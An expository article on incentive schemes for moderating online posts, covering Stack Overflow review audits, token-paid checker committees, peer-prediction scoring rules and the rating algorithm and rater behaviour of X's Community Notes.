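Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, mixes tests into the queues where experienced users review new posts and edits. Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?* explains that the site uses these "audits" because some reviewers were approving everything. An audit might be a deleted spam post or an answer with many favourable votes. For edits, software inserts random words that look plausible at first glance but make no sense. A reviewer who fails gets a warning, and repeated failures can lead to a suspension from reviewing for a few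 days or longer.

Reviewers can often recognise an audit by opening the original post. This is not considered a problem on Meta Stack Exchange, because anyone who investigates that far has already done the careful reading the audit is meant to encourage.

Faulty audits are more harmful. The software picks test posts automatically, partly from votes, so it can present a popular post that breaks the rules as an example of a good one. Chris S, a moderator on the related site Server Fault, reported failure rates above 50% in some areas and thought many of the audits could reasonably go either way. Someone clicking at random on a yes-or-no question would fail about half the time, so such audits do little to separate careful reviewers from careless ones.

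It is unclear whether audits improve reviewing. Meta Stack Exchange gives no before-and-after figures, and only moderators and employees can see the full results. One user commented in 2014 that the audit messages were condescending and had led them to stop reviewing. Unlike a validator, who can lose a deposit for not checking, a volunteer loses nothing by leaving. Passing an audit earns only the usual credit towards a badge, so audits can remove careless reviewers but give few people a reason to start reviewing.

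### When authors and checkers work together

All these schemes assume that a post's checker and author are not friends. Alechina and colleagues consider a group whose members volunteer to check posts and then approve one another's violations. The main defence in their scheme is to assign checkers at random. If 50 of a forum's 1,000 users belong to the group, a member's post goes to another member about 4.9% of the time.

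That is too often if the site tolerates only 1% of violations. Alechina and colleagues would have several people check each post and publish it only if all of them approve. With two checkers, the chance that both belong to the group falls to about 0.2%. Even if the group has 200 members, the chance that three checkers all belong to it is below 0.8%.

These figures assume that the system draws checkers from all users, but it draws only from volunteers. Members of the group can volunteer every time, while honest users stop when they have enough tokens, so the group's real chance is higher. However, in the earlier example, a checker who approves a friend's violation gives up 100 tokens, which discourages anyone who still needs tokens from doing so.

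A group of friends could also break the rules on purpose so that one of them finds the violation and collects the reward. Alechina and colleagues reply that the system chooses both the checker and the user who pays at random, so the group is as likely to pay as to collect. But in their example, only users with at least 100 tokens can be chosen to pay, so a group whose members mostly hold fewer would collect more often than it paid.

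TrueBit requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot, so a solver gains nothing by submitting a wrong answer and reporting it under another name. It also halves the total jackpot with each extra challenge, to stop people from claiming a larger share through several accounts. But a saboteur who finds a forced error can file a hundred challenges to reduce the jackpot to almost nothing, then submit a false result once honest checkers are discouraged and stop checking. To counter this, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers keep choosing tasks at random regardless of earlier jackpots. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance of catching the false result is more than 99%.

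## Scoring a committee's members against one another

A checker can prove that a photograph is copyrighted by pointing to the original, and a site can test its reviewers with spam it has already identified. Neither method works when a violation is a matter of judgement. Wikipedia expects its articles to be balanced, for example, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an article is. Without proof or a known correct verdict, the site can only compare one checker's opinion with another's. Game theorists call schemes that pay people based on such comparisons *peer prediction*.

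### Why a site shouldn't simply pay for agreement

The simplest rule pays two checkers whenever they give the same answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show how this can go wrong with an example from product reviews. Half the products are good and half are poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%, so 65% of buyers are satisfied overall.

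If Ana is dissatisfied, the product is more likely to be poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer, Ben, will be satisfied. If the site pays Ana for agreeing with Ben, she does better to say she was satisfied. Similarly, on a forum where most posts are fine, a checker who spots a subtle violation does better to call the post fine if paid for agreeing with another checker.

Under peer prediction, the site turns Ana's report into a forecast of Ben's. If she reports that she was satisfied, the site forecasts a 71% chance that Ben will be. If she reports that she was dissatisfied, it forecasts 54%. Once Ben has reported, Ana's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to his answer. This is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that people get the best average score from the forecast that matches what they really believe. Ana's average scores are:

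| Ana's real experience | She reports "satisfied" | She reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Dissatisfied | −0.75 | −0.69 |

In both rows the honest report scores higher. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, but the site can add the same constant to every score. Ana doesn't do the arithmetic. She only has to trust that the site does it properly and that Ben will be honest.

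The scores can also reward effort, because a buyer who tries the product can predict Ben's report better than one who doesn't. But the advantage is small. A buyer who tries the product and reports honestly scores −0.632 on average, compared with −0.656 for one who reports "satisfied" without trying it. If trying the product takes 1 unit of effort, the site must multiply every score by more than 41 to make it worthwhile. Ana's payment would then vary by up to 37 units depending on what she and Ben reported, which is a large risk for one unit of effort. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest reducing the variation by scoring each person against several others and paying the average.

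The site also has to know the probabilities in the example, which it can estimate from past reports. Ana must also know nothing about Ben that the site doesn't, which is harder to ensure. A checker who knows that the next checker supports the author's political party can score better by reporting what the next checker is likely to say. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser compare this to a "yes-man", who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. They recommend asking reviewers separately for each judgement that might help to predict the next person's report.

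### A committee that pays in tokens

*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) combines peer prediction with the tokens that users need to post. A violation is now a post that most members of the community would find unacceptable. A share *b* of posts are violations, and each checker misjudges a post with probability *µ*, whether or not it is a violation.

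The site picks *m* volunteers at random, where *m* is an even number, and publishes the post only if more than half of them vote "acceptable". Tokens then change hands as follows:

- A checker who votes "acceptable" with the committee receives nothing.
- A checker who votes against the committee's verdict, in either direction, pays the author one token.
- A checker who votes "violation" with the committee receives *R* tokens from the author.

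The reward depends on *e*, the probability that the other *m* − 1 members reach the wrong verdict:

*R* = (1 − *b*)/*b* − (1 − *b*)²*e* / (*b*²(1 − *e*) + *b*(1 − *b*)*e*),

which simplifies to

*R* = (1 − *b*)(1 − *e*) / (*b*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *b*)*e*).

The numerator is the probability that the post is fine and the others recognise this, and the denominator is the probability that the others vote "violation". The reward *R* is therefore close to the odds against a "violation" verdict. Someone who votes "violation" on every post without reading wins *R* just often enough to make up for the tokens lost on the other posts.

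Lemma 1 of Alechina and colleagues states that, under these payments, there is an equilibrium in which every volunteer reads the post and votes honestly. On average, volunteers who vote without reading the post lose tokens, and those who read it and vote honestly gain them.

Suppose one post in five is a violation (*b* = 0.2) and each of the committee's ten members misjudges one post in ten (*µ* = 0.1). A member's nine colleagues are almost never wrong together, so *R* is about 4 tokens.

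| What the checker does | Average tokens per post |
|---|---|
| Votes "violation" without reading | about 0 |
| Votes "acceptable" without reading | −0.2 |
| Reads the post and votes honestly | 0.62 |

Alechina and colleagues put the honest checker's average at about 1 − *b*, or 0.8, but this leaves out the checker's own mistakes. On the 20% of posts that are violations, an honest checker wins 4 tokens nine times in ten and loses 1 otherwise. On the other 80%, the checker loses 1 token one time in ten. The average is therefore 0.62 tokens per post.

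Ten honest checkers therefore cost the author an average of about 6.2 tokens per post, or 8 by the rougher figure. An acceptable post earns its author about one token, from the one checker in ten who misjudges it, while a violation costs about 35. An author who must be able to pay the whole committee needs 40 tokens before posting, and a newcomer who starts with none would have to do about 65 checks to earn them. The single-checker scheme avoided this by charging a random bystander. If only one post in a hundred is a violation, the reward rises to about 98 tokens and a violation costs its author nearly 900.

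Checkers can run out of tokens because they pay when they disagree with the verdict. Alechina and colleagues let them go into debt and keep checking. A checker deep in debt could leave and rejoin under a new name, but the researchers expect this to be very rare because honest checkers gain tokens on average.

### The limit on committee size

Each post needs *m* checks, so users must on average do *m* checks per post of their own. If a check takes effort *α* and a published post is worth 1 to its author, users have a reason to take part only if *mα* is below 1. With *α* at 0.05, ten checks take effort of 0.5, and with *α* at 0.1 they use up the whole value of the post. In the example, the committee rejects one post in five, so a submission is worth only about 0.8 on average and *mα* must be below that.

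Within this limit, Alechina and colleagues prove that users volunteer up to a threshold of *k* tokens, as with a single checker.

The committee deters deliberate violations better than the earlier scheme. That scheme had to tolerate some of them, because a single checker who is paid only for finds stops reading if nobody breaks the rules. In the committee model, checkers still have something to find because even well-meaning authors sometimes misjudge their own posts. If authors are wrong about one post in twenty, they gain from trying a deliberate violation only if it is worth about 18 times as much to them as a harmless post. But the community does ten checks on every post, whereas the earlier scheme needed at most one.

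### How often the committee gets it wrong

Alechina and colleagues aim for an error rate below 0.0005 and say that ten checkers achieve it for both kinds of error. The binomial formula confirms this for violations, which get through only if at least six of the ten checkers misjudge them. But an acceptable post needs six votes to be published, so five mistakes are enough to reject it, and their calculation leaves out these five-five ties.

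They also propose a two-stage committee to save work. Five people vote, and their verdict stands if at least four agree. Otherwise five more join them, and the post again needs more than five votes in all.

| Committee | Chance that a violation gets through | Chance that an acceptable post is rejected | Average checks per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members | 0.00015 | 0.0016 | 10 |
| Five, then five more if they are split | 0.00056 | 0.0017 | 5.4 |
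| Eleven members | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 11 |

The two-stage committee narrowly misses the target for violations and misses it by more for acceptable posts, but it nearly halves the work. A single committee of eleven can't tie and meets the target for both kinds of post. If 8,000 of 10,000 posts are acceptable, the committee of ten would wrongly reject about 13 of them and the committee of eleven between two and three.

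These rates depend on each checker being right nine times in ten and making mistakes independently of the others. On borderline posts, where each checker might be wrong 30% of the time, a committee of ten would let through 4.7% of violations and reject 15% of acceptable posts.

Friends are a smaller danger. If ten friends are among 500 volunteers, Alechina and colleagues calculate that two or more will sit on the same committee of ten less than 1.5% of the time. Even if two friends vote to accept a violation, they need four of the other eight members to misjudge it, which happens about once in 200 cases.

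The committee judges a post by estimating what most members would think of it, so a false claim about a vaccine counts as acceptable if most members find it plausible. Alechina and colleagues assume that judging a post takes no expertise. The scheme therefore suits rules about conduct or tone better than questions of fact.

### When everyone votes "acceptable"

If every checker votes "acceptable" without reading, the committee always agrees and nobody pays or receives anything. A checker who reads a post and reports a violation is outvoted and loses a token. Nobody gains by reading, so this is also an equilibrium. If every checker votes "violation", each wins *R* tokens from each author, which is another equilibrium until people stop posting.

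In the model, authors with enough tokens to post prefer the committee that approves everything, because they get 1 for every post and do no checks. When checkers do their work, authors get about 0.8 and do ten checks. The payoffs leave out the harm from violations, which is the reason for having checkers.

Alechina and colleagues acknowledge these equilibria but expect honest checking to prevail because most members want the community to enforce its rules. The free-rider problem remains, however, because a member can want the rules enforced and still leave the reading to the rest of the committee. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, cite several peer-prediction experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

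### Comparing answers across many posts

If each checker judges many posts, a site can remove the reward for agreeing without checking. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes paying one checker, Ana, for agreeing with another, Ben, on a post, then subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The method estimates chance agreement by comparing Ana's answers on some of her other posts with Ben's answers on different ones.

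If Ana and Ben both vote "acceptable" every time, they agree on 100% of posts, but their answers on unrelated posts match just as often, so they score zero. Someone who answers at random also scores zero on average. If both read carefully, with the same figures as before, they agree on 82% of posts. Each votes "violation" on 26% of posts, so their answers on unrelated posts match about 61.5% of the time. Each scores the difference, about 0.205 per post, which the site can multiply by whatever is needed to cover the effort of reading.

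Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. It is essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a post's checkers include someone who will always judge it honestly and better than a coin toss. The site doesn't need to know who that person is. But the smaller the chance, the larger the reward must be to make reading the post worthwhile when nobody else reads it.

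The reward also has to be larger when violations are rare. If 1% of posts are violations, two careful checkers score only about 0.013 per post, a sixteenth of the earlier figure, because chance alone would produce almost all of their agreement.

Dasgupta and Ghosh cover only yes-or-no answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to questions with more than two possible answers, such as "spam", "harassment" and "acceptable". In this version, no equilibrium pays more than the honest one, and people who don't look at the posts always earn less.

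### The trouble with cheap cues

These guarantees assume that a checker either examines a post properly or learns nothing about it. But a checker can see at a glance whether a post is long, badly spelled or written in capital letters. Gao and colleagues point out that lazy checkers can use such features to coordinate their answers.

Suppose that one post in five is in capitals, and that capitals have no bearing on whether a post breaks the rules. If all checkers vote "violation" on posts in capitals and "acceptable" on the rest, without reading them, they agree every time. Their answers on unrelated posts match only 68% of the time, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they score 0.32 per post, against 0.205 for careful checkers. In the token committee they would earn 0.8 tokens per post, against 0.62. On a political forum, the obvious cue would be the author's political side.

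Gao and colleagues prove that for any scheme that relies only on users' reports and must work without knowing in advance how people's judgements are related, there are situations in which everyone would be better off reporting the easy cue. Their proof uses a cue that follows exactly the same statistical pattern as the careful judgements. The site cannot tell the two kinds of report apart, so it must pay the same for both, and users do better with the cue because it takes no effort.

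The result does not strictly apply to the token committee or to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, because both use prior knowledge of the probabilities. This exception hardly helps the committee, whose members can coordinate without any cue by approving everything.

### Comparing some verdicts with a trusted judgement

A site can discourage checkers from agreeing without checking the posts by having trusted staff judge some of them. Stack Overflow's audits similarly test reviewers on posts whose correct verdict is presumed known. Gao and colleagues compare two schemes that score checkers against staff on some posts. One uses peer prediction on the rest, and the other pays a flat amount for them, whatever the checkers report.

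Gao and colleagues prove that the version with peer prediction needs more staff judgements than the one with flat payments, even though it uses more information. This holds for every peer-prediction scheme they know of that works without prior knowledge of the probabilities. Under peer prediction, a checker who gives up the shared cue and starts reading loses the reward for agreeing with everyone else, and the staff judgements have to outweigh that loss. Flat payments avoid this problem because a checker's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

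In the capital-letters example, suppose staff are always right and a full point is worth 100 times the effort of a check. Gao and colleagues score checkers against staff much as Dasgupta and Ghosh score them against each other, subtracting the agreement expected by chance. On a post that staff have judged, a careful checker then averages 0.256 points and one who uses the cue averages zero. If payments on the other posts are flat, staff need to judge about 4% of posts to make reading worthwhile. If the site uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on the other posts, staff must judge about a third of posts before everyone does better by checking carefully than by using the cue.

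Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks by the site as very wasteful at the scale needed. Their disagreement with Gao and colleagues is partly about what rewards cost. In the example, the site can halve the share of posts that staff judge by doubling the points for matching the staff's judgments. Gao and colleagues assume that points are free, as with grades or badges. If the rewards are money, or tokens whose total supply the site has to limit, the site may prefer to pay for more staff.

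The main practical evidence comes from peer grading. Gao and colleagues report that a system of this kind, in which students graded one another's work and teaching assistants marked a sample, worked well in a large class over three years. They also describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Staff check only the top layer, and each lower layer is scored against the one above it. Honest work is the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough reason to be honest and all students know which layer they are in.

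Another way to save staff time is to choose which posts to check by how members vote. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest sending cases with suspicious rating patterns to an outside expert. A committee that has approved 500 posts in a row without a dissenting vote would be an obvious candidate.

Staff judgements also bring back some of the central control that decentralised moderation was meant to replace. Checkers who know staff will judge a sample of their verdicts have a reason to predict what staff think, even when the community disagrees with them.

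### Checkers who need only a few more tokens

All these schemes give honest voting the highest average reward, which is enough only if every additional token is worth the same to the voter. A member of the token committee who needs four more tokens to post may care only about winning four at once. Voting "violation" without reading wins four tokens on 20% of posts, while reading and voting honestly wins them on 18%, because an honest checker misses one violation in ten.

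Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for schemes in which honesty gives at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score. They find that no existing scheme does this without strong assumptions about how people's judgements are related. A site can fix any of these schemes by using the score to set a member's chance of winning a fixed prize, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed earlier for people who dislike risk. But the lottery adds luck, so the outcome is a weaker sign of who worked hard.

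Their better solution for yes-or-no questions is "enforced agreement". Two people judge the same posts and score a point each time they agree, but the site fixes in advance how many "acceptable" answers each of them will have. If that number is 80 out of 100 and Ana answers "acceptable" every time, the site changes 20 of her answers, chosen at random, to "unacceptable", so she gains nothing by overusing the common answer. In most of the settings they simulated, fixing the split at half and half distinguished careful from careless work better than other schemes with the same guarantee.

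*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for rankings. Each person ranks a set of items and earns a point for every pair that another person, chosen at random, ranked in the same order. A forum could use this to have members sort reported posts from worst to mildest, which may be easier than deciding exactly where a rule applies.

Both papers strengthen the incentive to be honest when the other person is honest, but neither removes the equilibria in which nobody reads the content, so Gao and colleagues' objection still applies.

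When AI programs check posts, a site can also run the same program on the same post many times and compare its answers. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, scores a program by how much more often its answers match on one post than across different posts, which requires no other checker or known verdict. The method doesn't suit people, who would remember their earlier answer. It also rewards consistency, so a program that always labelled posts in capitals as violations could score well.

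### Committees, flags and counter-notices

A site may not need a committee if the people in a dispute will reveal how much a post matters to them. Chang, Segura and Zhang (2024), in *Decentralizing Content Moderation*, model a post that does harm *h* to one user and is worth *v* to its author. Each knows only their own figure. The site should remove the post if *h* is greater than *v*, and can choose between four procedures:

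- **Central decision.** The site removes the post with a fixed probability *p*, without learning anything about *h* or *v*.
- **Flagging.** The harmed user can pay a cost *c* to send a notice, and the site then removes the post with probability *p*.
- **Counter-notice.** The author can pay *c* to object to the notice. The harmed user must then pay *c* again to get a ruling.
- **Voting.** A notice leads to a vote among all users. Enough votes remove the post, and otherwise the site decides.

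Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1, and *h* and *v* are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under flagging, users complain only if *h* is above 0.2, since a notice works only half the time. Under counter-notice, the author objects if *v* is above 0.2, and a user who expects an objection complains only if *h* is above 0.4. A post with *h* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.6 therefore stays up under counter-notice, as it should, but has an even chance of coming down under flagging. A post with *h* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.1 always comes down under counter-notice, because its author won't object.

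The table shows the average loss per post in this example. The last row is for a version of counter-notice in which the two sides keep arguing until one gives up.

| Procedure | Loss from wrong removals | Loss from posts wrongly kept | Users' costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central decision | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Flagging | 0.043 | 0.084 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Counter-notice | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
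| Arguing until one side gives up | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The endless argument leads to no errors, because whoever cares more holds out longer, but users lose twice as much by arguing as they would from the errors of a coin toss. Chang and colleagues prove more generally that a free, immediate decision based on average harm and value is best for the two users once their losses from the process are counted. They find that, of the four procedures, counter-notice is best at avoiding wrong removals. Voting is best at removing harmful posts if the people harmed have enough votes, though votes don't reflect how strongly each voter feels.

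In the model, voting is free and voters already know their own interests, so it leaves out the work of reading a post. It also relies on a victim with a strong enough reason to complain. When a false post does a little harm to each of many readers, filing a notice may not be worthwhile for any of them. A committee can deal with such a post without waiting for a complaint.

But if a check takes as much effort as a notice, ten checks take 1 unit, three times the largest total in the table. For ordinary disputes between two users, a committee makes sense only after steps that take less effort have failed. Wikipedia works roughly this way. Editors argue on the talk page, then ask for a third opinion or go to a noticeboard where outside volunteers help. They take the case to an elected Arbitration Committee only as a last resort, and its decision is binding.

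## Tying a checker's standing to the final verdict

In the token committee, a checker who voted against the final verdict lost a token. X applies the same principle to Community Notes without tokens. Contributors who keep disagreeing with the final verdicts lose influence over later ones, and some never earn the right to write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues call this *consensus-based auditing* in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). The method spares X from judging posts itself, but it treats disagreement as a sign of bad work.

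### How X scores a note

X's software turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then searches for the values that best fit a formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published while they were building the system at Twitter:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's factor × note's factor)

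A factor is a positive or negative number that places a rater or a note on the main line of disagreement among contributors. If a rater and a note have factors with the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. A note is shown if its helpfulness reaches 0.40.

The software also penalises large values, and in the 2022 version it penalised helpfulness and leniency five times as heavily as the factors. It therefore attributes favourable ratings to a shared viewpoint where it can, and counts only the remainder towards the note's helpfulness.

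Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, no rater is especially lenient, and raters' factors are 0.7 on one side and −0.7 on the other. These are the values that fit the ratings exactly with the smallest penalty:

| Ratings | Note's helpfulness | Note's factor | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides rate it helpful | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| One side rates it helpful, the other not helpful | 0.30 | 0.71 | No |
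| Only one side rates it, always as helpful | 0.23 | 0.81 | No |

The note that only one side has rated gets the lowest score, although nobody has objected to it, and another rating from that side would hardly help. Each side therefore has its own free-rider problem, because no number of raters on one side can replace those missing from the other.

*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) describes the scoring steps three years later, with the same threshold of 0.40. It also shows that the software now runs several versions of the model and settles a note's status after two weeks. In 2022 a note counted as "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, while Alimohammadi and colleagues give −0.05 from later documentation. Notes that score between the "helpful" and "not helpful" thresholds stay undecided.

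The verdicts seem to have been better than those of a simple vote. In a December 2021 survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post. Notes chosen by a large majority of raters reduced agreement by 22%. In a later survey the model's notes reduced agreement by 26%, so the advantage may be smaller than it first appeared.

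### Whose ratings count and who may write

The software runs the model twice. After the first run it gives each note a provisional verdict and works out how often each rater's early ratings matched it. Only raters who matched at least 66% of the time count in the second run. X's documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, still gives this cut-off. A rating counts towards a rater's match rate only if it was made before the verdict and within 48 hours of the note's appearance, because X publishes the ratings after that and a later rater could copy the result. In the 2022 version, this filter and two tests of raters' own notes together removed about half of all raters and ratings.

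In September 2022 Twitter also announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes only after it reached five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual verdict and falls when it conflicts with it. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found the same threshold in X's 2025 documentation. A second score, Writing Impact, depends on the verdicts on a contributor's own notes. Contributors lose the right to write if three of their last five notes are judged "not helpful", and must then earn it back.

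Rating Impact partly addresses free riding. Anyone who wants to write notes must first rate some, and rating is now in shorter supply than writing. Users in the token scheme must similarly check posts before they can publish their own. But Rating Impact gives people who never want to write no reason to rate, and contributors have less reason to rate once they can write. According to a company notice reproduced in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022), the rule raised the average quality of notes so much that Twitter extended it to all contributors on 21 December 2022. The notice included no figures.

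Ratings on notes that never reach a verdict add nothing to a contributor's score, and about nine notes in ten never go on display. Suppose one note in ten reaches a verdict and each rating that matches the verdict adds one point. A newcomer who rated notes at random would need at least 50 ratings to earn five points. One who chose only notes that almost everybody would like could earn them with five. Wack and colleagues found that raters neglect hard claims, and the rule adds to this neglect by favouring easy, uncontested notes.

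The final verdict is also an imperfect standard for judging checkers. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When every rater rated every note, the software missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition they tried.

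Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who deliberately marked down good notes. The filter removed most of them when they were few. Once they formed a large enough minority, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings matched the consensus and passed the filter. A fairly small group already sets the verdicts on X. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), 20% of raters produce 80% of the ratings.

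### Raters before and after October 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues tested whether contributors began to rate strategically after Twitter introduced Rating Impact. X publishes every rating but not the factors, so they rebuilt the factors for each week from June 2022 to May 2023 by running the 31 December 2022 version of X's code on all the ratings up to that week. The code does not identify which side of the disagreement is which, so they called the larger side the majority. They split the data at 1 October 2022.

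| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average size of minority raters' factors | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, among 1,202 steady users | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Noted posts on controversial topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Noted posts on other topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.2% | 19.9% |

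The first two rows show that there were fewer raters on the minority side and that those who remained were closer to the centre. The average factor fell by 0.109, less than the margins that Alimohammadi and colleagues report around each average (±0.177 and ±0.215), so that row is weak evidence on its own.

The more striking change is in the correlation between each rating and the product of the rater's and the note's factors, among people who were active both before and after 1 October. The sides that the rater and the note were on predicted the rating well before that date and much less well afterwards. Randomly shuffling the ratings between the two periods produced a difference this large only about four times in a thousand.

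Alimohammadi and colleagues take this as a sign that minority raters had begun to rate as they expected the majority to. The same fall could also come from a change in what people rated. If a contributor moves from notes about elections to notes about faked animal photographs, their ratings will be less closely linked to their viewpoint, even if their opinions stay the same.

Raters did move in that direction. The number of helpful notes rose on both kinds of topic, partly because Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, but it rose half as much on controversial topics. The share of newly noted posts that were on controversial topics fell by 3.4 percentage points. Minority raters cut the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 points relative to other raters, without rating less overall. Contributors who had worked out that only decided notes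 count would behave this way.

The size of this shift depends on what counts as controversial. Alimohammadi and colleagues sorted the notes into topics in three ways, but the three methods gave the same topic for only 10.9% of the notes that all of them had classified. Their list counts arguments about the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial, but not climate change. When they instead defined controversy by the size of a note's factor, the helpful share fell from 14.3% to 8.0% on controversial notes and doubled on the others. The gap therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

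### What else changed that autumn

In its September announcement, Twitter also promised to admit larger groups of contributors and show notes to more people. Notes became visible to everyone in the United States on 6 October, five days after the dividing date. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company at the end of that month, and notes became visible worldwide on 10 December. Any of these changes could have affected who rated notes, which posts received them and how contributors behaved.

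Alimohammadi and colleagues also looked for a sudden break in a weekly measure of how clearly raters fell into two camps, and found that the division weakened abruptly at 1 October. But with weekly figures for nine weeks on each side, it is hardly possible to tell a change on 1 October from one on 6 October.

The comparison also lacks a baseline without auditing. The 66% filter was probably already in use, since X's documentation has special provisions for notes from before 18 May 2022. Early contributors who often disagreed with the verdicts were therefore losing influence before Rating Impact existed. The September rule added a score that contributors could see and made the right to write notes depend on it.

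The model's predictions also got worse, with average squared error rising by 117% on the current week's ratings and by 76% on the following week's. Alimohammadi and colleagues count this among the signs of strategic rating, but it fits poorly with the conformity explanation. If raters had all moved towards the same expected verdict, the note's helpfulness score would have accounted for much of the change, and their ratings should have become easier to predict, unless their guesses about the verdict varied widely. An influx of newcomers with short rating histories would also raise the error.

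### Early and new contributors

To distinguish changes in behaviour from changes in membership, Alimohammadi and colleagues split contributors into early ones, who were active before 1 October, and new ones, who joined between then and 1 January 2023. They compared each person's first factor after 1 October with their first factor after 1 January. Early contributors moved towards the majority side by 0.049 on average, while new ones hardly moved. The share on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among early contributors and from 50.3% to 49.5% among new ones.

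In the comparison, the estimated positions of the same early contributors moved and the newcomers were evenly split, so newcomers did not simply dilute the minority. The shift among early contributors also appears with X's code from May 2025, but the minority share then falls by only 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

It does not show that Rating Impact caused the move. A factor is a position relative to everyone else's, so if thousands of people join and rate new kinds of notes, the scale can change and someone who rates exactly as before can get a different number. The two groups also had unequal time to change. An early contributor's two measurements were about three months apart, while those of someone who joined in mid-December might be two or three weeks apart.

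The timing of the rule is a bigger problem. Until 21 December, eleven days before the second measurement, contributors admitted before September could write without reaching the threshold. It applied to new contributors from their first day. If the threshold made people conform, its effect should be clearest among the new contributors, yet half of them were on the minority side and stayed there.

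The conformity explanation could still hold if new contributors conformed from the start, and so had no shift left to make, and if the people who joined under Musk held even more varied views than their ratings showed. Early contributors may also have expected the rule to apply to them, or cared about their score for its own sake. The public data cannot settle this because it includes no comparable group that Twitter exempted from the rule throughout.

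Raters on Community Notes still disagree. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that some notes stop being displayed after they first appear, and that much of this is due to ratings from people with a different viewpoint. These ratings come after the verdict, when they ordinarily no longer affect the rater's record. People may dissent more freely when their record is not at stake, but far more people see a note once it is displayed, which could also explain the ratings.

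### A model of raters who guess the verdict

Alimohammadi and colleagues also describe conformity mathematically. A rater has an honest opinion of a note and a guess about what the final verdict will be. Reporting something far from either is unpleasant, and the best compromise is a weighted average:

reported rating = *ρ* × honest opinion + (1 − *ρ*) × expected verdict

The weight *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, and they assume that it falls as a note becomes more controversial. Suppose Ana's honest opinion of a note is 0.2 and she expects a verdict of 0.9. She reports 0.34 if the subject is calm and *ρ* is 0.8, and 0.62 if it is heated and *ρ* is 0.4.

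They prove that when everyone reports honestly (*ρ* = 1), X's method converges to each note's true helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. When *ρ* is below 1, it converges to the wrong value for at least some notes. Adding raters doesn't correct the error, because each brings the same distortion. Raters with mild minority views also look like members of the majority, so the minority seems smaller than it is.

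These results would hold even if the pressure to conform were the same on every note. The assumption that it is greatest on controversial notes only determines where the distortion is worst, and that assumption does not fit X's rules very well. A note that splits the two sides usually stays undecided, and a rater loses nothing by dissenting honestly on an undecided note. Dissent is riskiest where almost everyone agrees and a verdict is nearly certain. The model fits a jury better, because every jury case ends in a verdict. On X, the rules probably affect which notes people rate more than how they rate them.

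### Weighting raters by consistency

The alternative that Alimohammadi and colleagues propose ignores whether a rater agreed with the verdict. It works in four steps:

1. Fit X's formula to all the ratings as before.
2. For each rating, subtract the prediction from what the rater actually gave. The difference is called a residual.
3. Average each rater's squared residuals, which gives the variance.
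4. Fit the formula again, giving each rater a weight of one divided by that variance.

A rater who typically differs from the prediction by 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and a weight of 25. One who typically differs by 0.4 has a weight of about 6, so their ratings count a quarter as much. Consistently rating from a minority viewpoint does not lower a rater's weight, because the prediction already accounts for that viewpoint through the rater's factor.

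On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the new method predicted the following week's ratings better than X's formula. Its average error was 5.7% smaller and its median error 28% smaller, so it improved typical predictions much more than the worst ones.

Forecasting ratings better does not necessarily lead to a better choice of notes, and the test did not check whether the notes that scored well were accurate. The proof that these weights are best assumes that everyone rates honestly. Alimohammadi and colleagues say that whether the method would change strategic behaviour is a separate question.

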